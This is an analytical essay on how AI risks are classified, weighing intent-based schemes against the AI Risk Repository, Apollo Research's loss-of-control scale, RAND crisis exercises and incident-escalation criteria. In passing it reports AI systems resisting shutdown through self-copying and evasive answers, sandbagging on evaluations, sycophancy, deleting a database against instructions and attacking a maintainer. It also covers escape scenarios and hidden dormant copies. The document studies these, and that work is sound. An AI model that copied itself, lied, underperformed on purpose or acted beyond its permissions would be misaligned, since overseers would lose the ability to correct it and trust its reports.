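Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment relative to the developer's intent, so none of their four areas covers the harm done when a developer builds a system to cause harm and the system obeys. Neither the user nor the system is acting against the developer's intent. The harm is not a mistake, and it is not structural either, because the developer could have prevented it by behaving differently. The omission is understandable in a company's plan for its own products, since few companies would name themselves as a threat.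 A government that adopted the four areas would have to add malicious developers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more flexibly, as a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. By this definition, a system that helps its developer seize power is aligned with the developer but misaligned with society. Calling a system "misaligned" is therefore ambiguous without specifying whose intentions it conflicts with.

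In a comment on Krueger's post, Bensinger considered a harder case, in which someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align it. He would count the resulting disaster as an accident, because the developer's wishes make no difference if the system does not follow them. That is reasonable for alignment researchers, who would need the same techniques if the developer had good intentions. But the police would still want to know that someone had tried to become a dictator.

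Byrnes imagined a war in which generals on each side want their AI to help them win, even at the cost of innocent lives, and the two systems together kill everyone. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse. Krueger thought it would be odd to say the designers intended the outcome, and suggested treating intentions as "incomplete specifications". The generals wanted victory and accepted some deaths, but they probably never decided how many would be too many. Byrnes answered that such cases are exceptions, and that an AI system that seeks power and kills everyone has clearly gone against its designers' wishes. He is right about that scenario. Krueger's point matters more for wars and commercial races, where people often have only a rough idea of what they are willing to risk.

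The AI system's own intent adds another complication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it would be shut down and replaced. When a manager asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server, it answered evasively. Its written reasoning had noted that admitting what it did might lead people to find another way to shut it down. Later it decided to "play dumb" and claimed to be the replacement.

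If this happened in a company, an investigator who considered only people's intentions would record an accident, because nobody wanted the model to copy itself. One who also considered the model's aims would record a deliberate act, even if both agreed on every command the model ran and every word it wrote. The experiment shows how the same event can be intentional or accidental depending on whose intent counts. It is weak evidence about what models do unprompted, because the researchers told this one to put its goal above everything else.

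### Should people speak of an AI system's intent?

The main reason to speak of an AI system's aims is to predict what it will do next. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. During training, nobody could tell from the agent's behaviour whether it was heading for the coin or for the place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The researchers could test whether the agent was trying to reach that place without deciding whether it was conscious.

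A system's aims also matter for defence, because a system that is trying to achieve something may adapt to defences, as terrorists do. Suppose a system cut off three cities because it was trying to protect equipment whatever the consequences. Operators who knew this would expect it to cut off other cities too, while operators who knew only which cities it cut off might just forbid it to cut off those three.

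One reason to describe only behaviour is that investigators can determine what a system did more reliably than why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. It states that such definitions assume nothing about whether AI systems are conscious or have experiences. It also warns that techniques for explaining a model's internal workings depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

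Words such as "knowingly" can also suggest more guilt than the evidence supports. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that trades shares and is trained with rewards for making money and penalties for being caught trading on inside information. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades were legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud, and they would still count this as misalignment. This classification helps engineers by directing them to the faulty training. But a court would not normally say that a trader unaware of a fraud had committed it knowingly.

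Krueger also worries that describing the AI system as the adversary may make its developer look like a victim, even if the developer ignored obvious warnings.

However, a description of behaviour in a single incident often leaves out why the system behaved that way, which people need to know. If a chatbot praises a bad argument, it may have misjudged the argument, or it may have learned to flatter users. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which a model's assessment of an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80% of the time. Researchers can detect flattery by keeping the argument the same and changing what the user claims to think of it. A behavioural description can therefore distinguish flattery from error, but only if it covers many situations, which brings it close to a description of what the system is trying to do.

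The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether tests show how a system behaves elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The more common such behaviour is, the less evaluators can infer from good conduct in tests, and the more they have to ask about the aims behind it.

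It seems reasonable to say that an AI system aims at a result if it keeps pursuing that result when circumstances change. This use of "aim" does not imply that the system is conscious or deserves blame. An investigator could then report that a system had aimed at a harmful result and that its developer had been reckless, without treating either finding as an excuse for the other.

### The three categories of the International AI Safety Report

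The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions are cases in which AI systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways", so they include both mistakes and misalignment. This makes incidents easier to classify, because nobody has to decide what an AI system knew, but it puts a chatbot that invents a fact in the same category as a system that resists shutdown. The report separates the two only at the next level down, under "reliability challenges" and "loss of control".

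The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described malfunctions as causing "unintended harm", whereas the 2026 edition calls the behaviour "unexpected". If a company releases a chatbot knowing that it will sometimes give dangerous medical advice, the harm is unintended but expected. Read literally, the newer wording would leave out the reckless cases that concern Krueger, though the omission is probably unintentional.

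The 2026 edition counts loss of control as a malfunction, but acknowledges that a person could direct an AI system to undermine human control. That person might be malicious, think that people should have less control over AI, or have ethical objections to restricting it. In "passive" loss of control, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them. The report discusses similar scenarios under systemic risks. It says that its categories can overlap, and loss of control is a good example because it could result from misuse, malfunction or gradual dependence.

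Systemic risks in the 2026 edition are narrower than the structural risks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. They come from the widespread use of AI, and the two that the edition covers are its effects on jobs and on people's autonomy. It discusses the pressure on companies to trade safety for speed mainly in its chapter on managing risk. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for something else, the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models.)

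An earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), handled such pressure more neatly by distinguishing risks from "cross-cutting risk factors", which are conditions that contribute to several risks. On this approach, the Uber crash would be a malfunction and competition would be one of the factors behind it, so nobody would have to choose between calling the crash an accident and calling it structural. Competition could also contribute to misuse, for example if a company released a model before testing its safeguards.

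The 2026 edition takes a similar approach in its section on loss of control. It lists three conditions for an AI system to escape human control. The system must have sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The environment includes the system's permissions, such as whether it can run code, move money or open accounts. Limiting these permissions would reduce the danger whether the tendency came from a person's instructions or from misalignment.

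## Two AI schemes that do not sort by intent first

Google DeepMind sorts AI risks into four areas, starting with who has bad intent. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) record intent as one field among several. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, set intent aside and measure the harm.

### Why the MIT repository has two taxonomies

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected existing classifications of AI risks. They searched for English-language papers and reports, using software that learned from their choices and helped them decide when to stop screening. Experts recommended additional documents. The final 74 documents, all but five from after 2020, described 1,725 risks in total.

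To sort the risks, Slattery and colleagues took a published taxonomy, tried it on a sample, changed it wherever the risks didn't fit, and repeated the process. They gave up on a single taxonomy because some of the lists they had collected covered how, when or why a risk might arise but few particular harms, while others covered particular harms, such as leaked medical records, but little about causes. Causal categories were too broad to describe a particular harm, and categories of harm had no place for a cause. They therefore built one taxonomy of causes and one of harms, and used both on the same database.

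The Causal Taxonomy has three fields, and each risk gets one value in each field.

| Field | Main values | "Other" |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human or AI, depending on whose decision or action causes the risk | People and AI cause it together, or the source is unclear |
| Intent | Intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is unexpected | The source doesn't say, or the risk could be either |
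| Timing | Before or after deployment, meaning use by the public or other end users | Both, or the source doesn't say |

The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

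Slattery and colleagues describe the domains as sorting risks by their effects, but the domain "Malicious actors and misuse" is based on intent. A false story about an election belongs there if a propagandist got an AI system to write it, but under misinformation if a chatbot invented it by mistake, even though voters read the same words.

Slattery and colleagues also favor intent when they classify autonomous weapons. An early draft listed the weapons under the safety of AI systems, but the final version puts them under misuse, because they mostly attribute the harm to a deliberate decision by the people who control the weapons. They acknowledge that such a weapon could also malfunction and do harm that nobody intended. A reader looking for that failure would have to think to look under misuse, among crimes and attacks.

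### What counts as intentional in the repository

Slattery and colleagues coded 1,480 of the 1,725 risks in the Causal Taxonomy. Most of the rest were too vague to code or not really risks. They classed 35% of the coded risks as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as other. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to people, and classed 62% as arising after deployment.

The first figure is larger than the share of misuse, because "intentional" also covers harms that an AI system expects while pursuing a goal. In the detailed figures, people intend about 23% of the coded risks and AI systems about 8% or slightly more. Counting every intentional risk as misuse would overstate misuse by about half.

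The percentages are also based on descriptions of risks rather than incidents. If twenty documents warn about faked videos, the database has at least twenty entries for them. It doesn't record likelihood or severity, so the equal shares show only that writers on AI risk have described intentional and unintentional harm about equally often.

The 30% in the "other" class is hard to interpret because it combines risks that could arise either way with risks whose description was unclear. An early version coded these separately, but Slattery and colleagues merged them to keep the scheme simple. The merger does little harm in a survey of the literature, but it would matter more in a record of incidents, where an unknown cause calls for an investigation and a risk that could arise either way calls for two sets of precautions.

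### Coding a misaligned AI system

In the earlier example, an AI system cuts off power to several cities because its operators rewarded it for keeping equipment from overloading. The entity is AI, since the system decided to cut the power. Intent depends on whether the blackout was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. If the system predicted that the cities would lose power and went ahead, the harm is intentional even though no person wanted it. The timing is after deployment. The closest subdomain is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", where the repository puts misalignment.

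Two other blackouts with the same effects would get different codes.

| Cause of the blackout | Entity | Intent | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker uses AI to attack the grid | Human | Intentional | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| An AI system cuts the power to protect equipment | AI | Intentional | AI pursuing its own goals |
| An AI system can't cope with unusual sensor readings | AI | Unintentional | Lack of capability or robustness |

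This is an advantage over a single list. A security team can search for intentional hazards and find both the hacker and the misaligned system, either of which might work around a defence. A team that tests AI systems can search by entity and find both the misaligned system and the system that misread its sensors.

The coding depends on how the original author described the risk, however, because the coders tried not to infer anything the author had not written. If the author blamed the engineers for choosing a bad reward, the coders might have labeled the risk human, unintentional and pre-deployment. The repository's figures show this variation. In the misalignment subdomain, 52% of the risks are coded as intentional, 14% as unintentional and 34% as other. The subdomain for lack of capability is more consistent, with 72% unintentional and only 5% intentional. An official who searched for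 unintentional risks to find accidents would therefore find most capability failures and miss most misalignment risks.

The main reason is that the definition of "intentional" refers to "a goal" without specifying whose. The Causal Taxonomy grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which an AI system could become dangerous "independently". Slattery and colleagues at first translated "independently" as unintentional. In the final database, the most common code for misalignment is an AI system acting intentionally. The risk had not changed, but the coders were apparently now counting the AI system's own goals.

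The entity field can also mislead regulators. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements and risks from AI actions with technical standards. For the blackout, this would direct attention to the system and away from the people who chose its reward, even though the repository describes misalignment as something people may introduce during design. Slattery and colleagues concede that many risks come from people and AI systems together.

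It is also unclear whether outsiders would choose the same codes. A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and nobody has formally tested the scheme with other coders. Misalignment would be a good first test, because coders could reasonably disagree about both the entity and the intent.

### Seven dimensions and no order of priority

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* covers fewer risks but uses more fields, describing six risks on seven dimensions. The risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

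| Dimension | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional from unintentional harm |
| Competency | An AI system that succeeds at something harmful from one that fails at something useful |
| Entity | Harm from people, from AI, or from both together |
| Polarity | Harm from one agent from harm that arises between several |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes from feedback loops and cascades |
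| Reach | Harm to those involved from harm to outsiders |
| Order | Direct effects from the later effects they set off |

Chin attaches precautions to the values on each dimension, so classifying a risk on only one dimension can leave out useful precautions. On the intent dimension, the only precautions for an unintentional risk are failure analysis and better accountability. These would do little to protect against a misaligned system, since failure analysis happens only after a failure. But if the analyst also records AI as the entity, the precautions include finding ways to monitor AI agents and developing AI systems that do not act on their own. Recording that the system was competent adds tests for dangerous capabilities. A misaligned system can therefore get sensible precautions even if the analyst decides that nobody intended the harm.

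More fields also mean more chances to choose a poor value. Chin describes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalised and first-order. "Internalised" means that the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved, which is a poor description of a virus released among strangers. The choice matters in practice because the precautions listed under reach, such as assessing the system's wider impact, apply only when the harm falls on outsiders.

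Chin also traces each risk from hazard to harm. For these weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Because the chain starts with the model rather than the attacker, much of it would also apply if a misaligned AI system released the virus. This part of Chin's approach sorts by mechanism and avoids the problem of whose intent counts.

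Neither scheme specifies which field comes first. Chin's seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, not counting the "variable" value Chin uses when a dimension isn't central to a risk. The MIT repository's three causal fields allow 27, or 648 when combined with its 24 subdomains. No government will set up an office for each combination, so someone has to decide which field determines who handles a risk. Sorting by entity first would assign misaligned and faulty systems to the same office, while sorting by intent first might group misaligned systems with hacking.

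Choosing which field to sort by first involves values as well as facts, as Morgan and colleagues found with risk rankings. Recording several fields postpones that choice. This is useful in a shared database, because different users can regroup the same entries without coding them again. It is less useful in a law or a budget, where a risk that could belong to three offices may be assigned to none of them.

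### Apollo Research's scale for loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, began with a disagreement over how to define loss of control. An AI coding system had deleted a company's live database after people told it not to make changes. The deletion arguably counts as loss of control under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines the term partly as losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model. It does not count under the *International AI Safety Report*, because the people involved regained control easily.

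Stix and colleagues responded by measuring loss of control by degree, on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting damage already under way. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, rather than standing the fallen ones back up.

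The scale has three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. The deleted database is an example.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Stix and colleagues take the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control from the US Strategic National Risk Assessment. The Department of Homeland Security led this assessment in 2011 to identify the natural, technological and adversarial incidents that most threatened the country. Stix and colleagues report that an earthquake, flood, hurricane, wildfire or cyberattack on physical infrastructure counted as a national-level event if it caused more than $100 million in direct economic losses, while a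 cyberattack on data had to cost at least $1 billion. They adjusted the higher figure for inflation to about $1.4 billion.

A single threshold makes AI incidents easier to compare with each other, but harder to compare with other hazards. Suppose an AI system causes a blackout that costs $500 million. On Apollo's scale, it counts only as a deviation. If a flood or a hacker had caused the same blackout, it would have far exceeded the assessment's threshold, even after inflation. An agency that used Apollo's scale to decide which incidents deserved national attention would therefore require more damage from an AI failure than from a flood.

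### Where the twelve scenarios fall

To see what researchers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or widely supported definitions. Only 12 of these, from eight works, had enough detail for a cost estimate. They then converted each cost into a score with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

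On this scale, multiplying the cost by ten adds about seven points, and the $1.4 billion threshold falls at 62. The table gives their cost estimates and the scores calculated from the formula.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system copies itself and steals from financial systems | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant gradually makes people more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
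| AI systems running power grids cause months of blackouts | $2.3 trillion | 84 |
| A military AI system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and starts a conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A cybersecurity AI system locks people out of vital services | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down an economy that has come to depend on AI | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
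| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The four extinction scenarios are strict loss of control, the other eight are bounded, and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers mostly reserve the term "loss of control" for events above the national threshold. This probably describes the literature correctly, but it is weak support for putting the threshold there. They looked for works about future AI risks and dangerous capabilities, and people writing on those subjects have little reason to describe a $20 million mishap in detail. The cost requirement also removed 28 of the 40 scenarios, and nobody knows how those would have been classified.

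Some of the estimates depend heavily on one assumption. For the email assistant, Stix and colleagues assumed that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder would rise by one percentage point, then multiplied the extra cases by the average medical cost. If they had assumed a rise of 0.2 points, the cost would have been about $1.3 billion and the scenario would have counted as a deviation. The scenario gives no figure for the rise, and they chose one point as a conservative assumption.

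### The limits of money as a measure

Stix and colleagues have reasonable grounds for measuring harm in money. Disasters that hurt more people usually cost more, and so do longer blackouts and recessions. Cost estimates already exist for pandemics and hurricanes, so imagined AI disasters are easier to compare with them.

The biggest problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same estimate for both axes, severity and persistence. They explain that the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately, and they consider the two roughly equivalent for these twelve cases. But as a result, the chart contains no more information than a single list of costs. It cannot show a disaster that is terrible but brief, or one that does little damage but is almost impossible to stop. Stix and colleagues list such cases as a subject for further research.

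Stix and colleagues' estimate for power grids values undelivered electricity at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. At those prices, a three-day blackout could cross the $1.4 billion threshold while cutting off less than half a percent of US electricity demand. Several large cities could easily use that much. The blackout would then count as bounded loss of control, which is supposed to be difficult to contain, even if the operators could have ended it at any time by switching the AI system off.

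The opposite error could be more dangerous. Like China's severity levels, a scale based on money gives little weight to near misses. An AI system that had secretly copied itself to other servers would count as a deviation until it did costly damage, however hard it was to remove. Stix and colleagues recognise that people can lose control gradually before any damage appears, and that deviations may be early warnings. They nevertheless leave deviations out of the rest of their analysis, which excludes the only incidents in their report that have happened.

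Money is also a poor measure of the worst outcomes. One method behind the extinction estimate values a human life at $50,000, and the other adds up the world's wealth. Stix and colleagues left out scenarios in which people survive but permanently lose power over their future, because they found these too uncertain to price. Those scenarios are the plainest cases of loss of control, and a monetary measure could miss the harm in them because a world ruled by AI systems could be very rich.

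### Misalignment and malfunction in one class

The three degrees do not depend on causes, but Stix and colleagues also discuss what might trigger a loss of control. They name misalignment and "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended for some other reason. In one example, users asked an old language model about a rare string of characters, and it explained the word "distribute" instead. Stix and colleagues class both triggers as malfunction, whereas the two would usually fall into different ones of Google DeepMind's four areas.

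It makes sense for Stix and colleagues to put misaligned and faulty systems in one class, given the precautions they recommend. They concentrate on where people use an AI system, what tools it has and what it may do with them, because researchers disagree about which abilities and tendencies would lead a system to escape control. For example, a system that manages someone's email doesn't need permission to delete messages, since it can archive them instead. Without that permission, the system is unlikely to destroy the user's correspondence, so a company can withhold it before anyone knows whether the system is misaligned or faulty.

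But the same precaution may be weaker against misalignment. A misaligned system might persuade the user to grant the missing permission, which a faulty one would not try to do. Stix and colleagues warn about such manipulation and advise developers to plan for it. The two problems also need different research. Better methods of training and supervising AI systems could reduce misalignment, but Stix and colleagues expect pure malfunctions to occur even if researchers solve alignment completely.

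The shared class also fits badly when nothing has malfunctioned. Stix and colleagues consider loss of control implausible without a malfunction, and mention misuse only as a possible cause of one. If someone deliberately released an AI system built to escape human control, the event would have no recognised trigger, though it would still get a score because the scale measures only damage.

People who have to prevent these events need more information than the score provides. Bounded loss of control includes both the military system that misreads Chinese manoeuvres and the AI system that secretly prepares a lethal virus. Better judgement about other countries' intentions might have stopped the first system from launching its drones, but better judgement about people could help the second hide its attack.

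## Responding before anyone knows who or what caused the harm

Officials can use a scale based on damage, such as the three degrees of loss of control in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), without deciding whether anyone meant the harm. This is useful at the start of an emergency, when they have to make many decisions but may not yet know whether they are dealing with a foreign government, a criminal gang or an AI system that no person is directing.

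### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional AI crisis that RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four times in 2025 with different groups. In the two-hour exercise, a facilitator leads ten to sixteen people through two turns. They play the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president on national security.

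In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the US government can't tell who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through computer systems around the world and have started taking over factories. Nobody knows the agents' goals, and the agents don't communicate.

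What the players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Essential partner |

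The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They therefore wanted the government to get much faster at attribution (finding out who or what caused an attack).

The conflict is mostly about China, though. The players wanted to work with Beijing if the culprit was a terrorist group or a rogue AI agent. Sorting by intent would have put the Chinese government and the terrorists together as deliberate attackers, although the two cases call for opposite policies towards China. The diplomatic response depended more on who was responsible than on whether the attack was deliberate.

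The table also leaves out the possibility that the agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory by accident. The players asked for ways to find the origin or owner of an AI agent and, separately, for ways to tell an accident from an intentional attack. They were right to separate the two, because a president who knew only that the agents were Chinese might go to war over an accident.

Smith and colleagues also found that the players wanted a plan for responding to the attack no matter who was responsible. The plan would let the government identify compromised systems, including robots, track them and shut them down. The players thought the United States had neither worked out such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. They described measures that made sense under every theory of the attack as "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure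 and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous drones and vehicles.

### Which tasks depend on the cause?

The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. A government has to identify a culprit before it can retaliate, negotiate or make an arrest. Operators can mostly find the affected systems, disconnect them and restore services without knowing who or what caused the harm. An engineer who finds strange commands reaching a water pump should cut the connection and run the pump by hand, whether the commands come from a foreign army or a confused AI agent.

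In practice, responding to harm is not fully separate from finding out who or what caused it. In all four exercises, the players wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and they said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. So a government that doesn't know the cause may shut down more than it needs to.

The term "no-regret" is also too generous. Isolating a data centre makes sense whoever the attacker is, but officials would regret it if the data centre hadn't been compromised and a hospital had relied on it. The players didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how much their emergency measures would harm the public.

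*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* presents the best case against a single response plan. It divides loss of control into adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control, and accidental ones, which arise from complexity or from dependence on AI. Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading in a crash or automatically shut down a nuclear reactor. These act at once, and operators can reset them quickly once the chain of events is broken. Adversarial incidents call for a series of increasingly severe measures. Officials must authorise each one and keep it in place until they have verified that the AI system is no longer a threat.

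The argument for this division is that an adversary adapts to the response, whereas an accident stops once someone separates the systems feeding it. That is a good reason to treat them differently, much as we treat terrorists differently from storms. But the paper excludes detection and verification from its scope, so it doesn't explain how responders would know which kind of incident they faced. It describes a case in which many AI systems interact so that they seem to be acting together against people, although none of them has that aim. Responders would probably mistake this for an attack.

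The first steps also overlap. At the lowest level of severity, the paper recommends isolating particular systems in an adversarial incident, and using kill switches and sandboxing (confining a system to a closed environment) in an accidental one. At the next level, it recommends dividing up networks in both. The two cases differ more when operators want to switch systems back on. After an accident, they may only need to disable whatever was coordinating the systems. But an adversarial AI system might have hidden dormant copies of itself on other people's devices, and those copies would start up again once the network was back.

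Responders who don't know the cause could therefore disconnect quickly, as they would in an accident, and reconnect slowly, as they would with an adversary. This works if the disconnected system is a chatbot, but it could be disastrous if it is a power grid, so knowing the cause first matters more when the measure does more harm. The paper reserves the shutdown of power and production for cases in which officials are extremely confident about the threat, because it could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

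### When does an incident become an emergency?

Knowing who is responsible doesn't tell officials when to declare an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members facing a crisis in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

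Here the culprits were criminals and the harm was plainly misuse, but the officials still spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They had to decide how many attacks, and how fast, would turn a routine problem for security agencies into one for the cabinet. That depends on the consequences of the attacks, so knowing the criminals' motives would not have settled it.

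Other problems made the decision harder. The governments had no baseline assessment of which systems were exposed to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They also relied on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. And because the state had publicly funded the developer, acting against it meant admitting a failure. Agreeing on a threshold in advance would at least make it harder for officials to delay the decision for that reason.

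RAND had found the same gap a year earlier. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (July 2025) reported that AI companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making AI incident reporting compulsory.

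They also wanted governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Their own definition covers situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". This describes the problem reasonably well, but it would be a poor test for deciding when to respond. To establish that the consequences were unintended, an official would first have to rule out that someone had released the system on purpose, which could take months.

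Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose criteria that avoid this difficulty. They considered 27 features of an incident and built a series of eight tests from them. The tests sort incidents by whether they need international coordination, an alert, or no international response. They left intent out because the decision to escalate doesn't require it, responders can rarely determine it when they first assess an incident, and public health already makes such decisions without it. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has to report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate.

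Their scheme also assigns an incident the highest level, even if it has caused no damage yet, when an AI system has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when a model's weights have left the developer's systems, or when the developer has lost control of the model. These triggers describe steps in the mechanism, so they would cover the near misses that scales based on losses leave out.

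Gomez and colleagues tried the scheme on ten real incidents. Five reached the highest level, two produced an alert and three needed no response. One alert concerned an AI coding agent that had researched a software maintainer and attacked him publicly after he rejected its code. They could still classify the incident even though nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, and so nobody could be sure whether a person had wanted the attack.

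The scheme does, however, depend on one fact about the cause, which is whether AI was involved. It excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian authorities had disrupted, because nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI. Any filter for AI incidents must exclude some cases, but this one might also have excluded the cyberattack in the first turn of RAND's American exercise, before anyone had traced it to AI agents. Gomez and colleagues reduce this risk by letting assessors record how confident they are that AI played a part. Connecting AI thresholds to the existing ones for cyberattacks and power failures would still be safer, because an incident of unknown cause would then reach someone who can act.

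Ten incidents are also a small test, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

### What crisis exercises can and cannot show

Exercises like RAND's are useful for finding out what people would ask for in a crisis and which plans don't exist. If a former deputy secretary asks how to shut down a particular class of robots and nobody in the room knows, that is a real gap, even though the attack is fictional. They can also reveal disagreements. In two of the American sessions, for example, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

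The Robot Insurgency exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is, or whether the measures the players chose would have worked. Nobody had to shut down a real network. The players also had two hours, no angry voters and no preparation, so real officials might be more careful or more reckless.

The finding about attribution needs particular caution. RAND wrote a scenario with an unknown attacker and invited the players to consider who was responsible, so it isn't surprising that they found the question important. The scenario also gave them a definite answer after a week, which real investigators may not get. A better test would check whether groups that can attribute the attack quickly make better decisions than groups that can't. Smith and colleagues suggested that future players might have that ability.

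The groups weren't a cross-section of government either. According to Smith and colleagues' attendance figures, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials were in one session. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between sessions, so differences between groups are hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues call their results an "initial view", which seems right.

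AI companies also hold exercises, partly to prepare for the political aftermath. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Curi expects a fight over blame whether AI agents escape from a company's tests or a criminal misuses a released model. OpenAI told Curi that it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios but doesn't treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Executives preparing for a political fight have good reason to care who or what caused the harm, but their plans may do little to help a city that has lost its water supply.

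A later scenario in RAND's series involved a biological crisis, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting proposals included better biological surveillance and early warning. Such a system can detect an outbreak even when nobody knows whether it is natural, and a real outbreak in Oregon shows how much health officials can do without knowing this.

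### The Dalles, 1984

In September 1984, people in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 10,500, began to fall ill with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. *Case Study III*, a teaching case from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that the county health department received the first reports on 17 September, from people who had eaten at two local restaurants. By the end of the week, the state laboratory had found *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, in samples from about 15 patients. Some patients had eaten from salad bars. When more cases appeared the following week, officials closed the salad bars but not the restaurants, and called in the state health department and the CDC.

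Investigators eventually counted 751 cases. From 1980 through 1983, the local health department had recorded only 16 samples that tested positive for any kind of salmonella.

Local, state and federal investigators worked for more than six weeks but couldn't find any single food that explained the outbreak. Some residents told them to look at restaurant employees, or at members of a nearby religious commune. The commune, built on a ranch by followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, was in a dispute with the county over land use. The investigators asked restaurant managers about disgruntled staff and learned nothing useful. They concluded that the illness was linked to salad bars and that the bacteria had probably spread in some complicated way, since the cases came in two separate clusters. They could neither prove nor rule out that someone had caused the outbreak on purpose.

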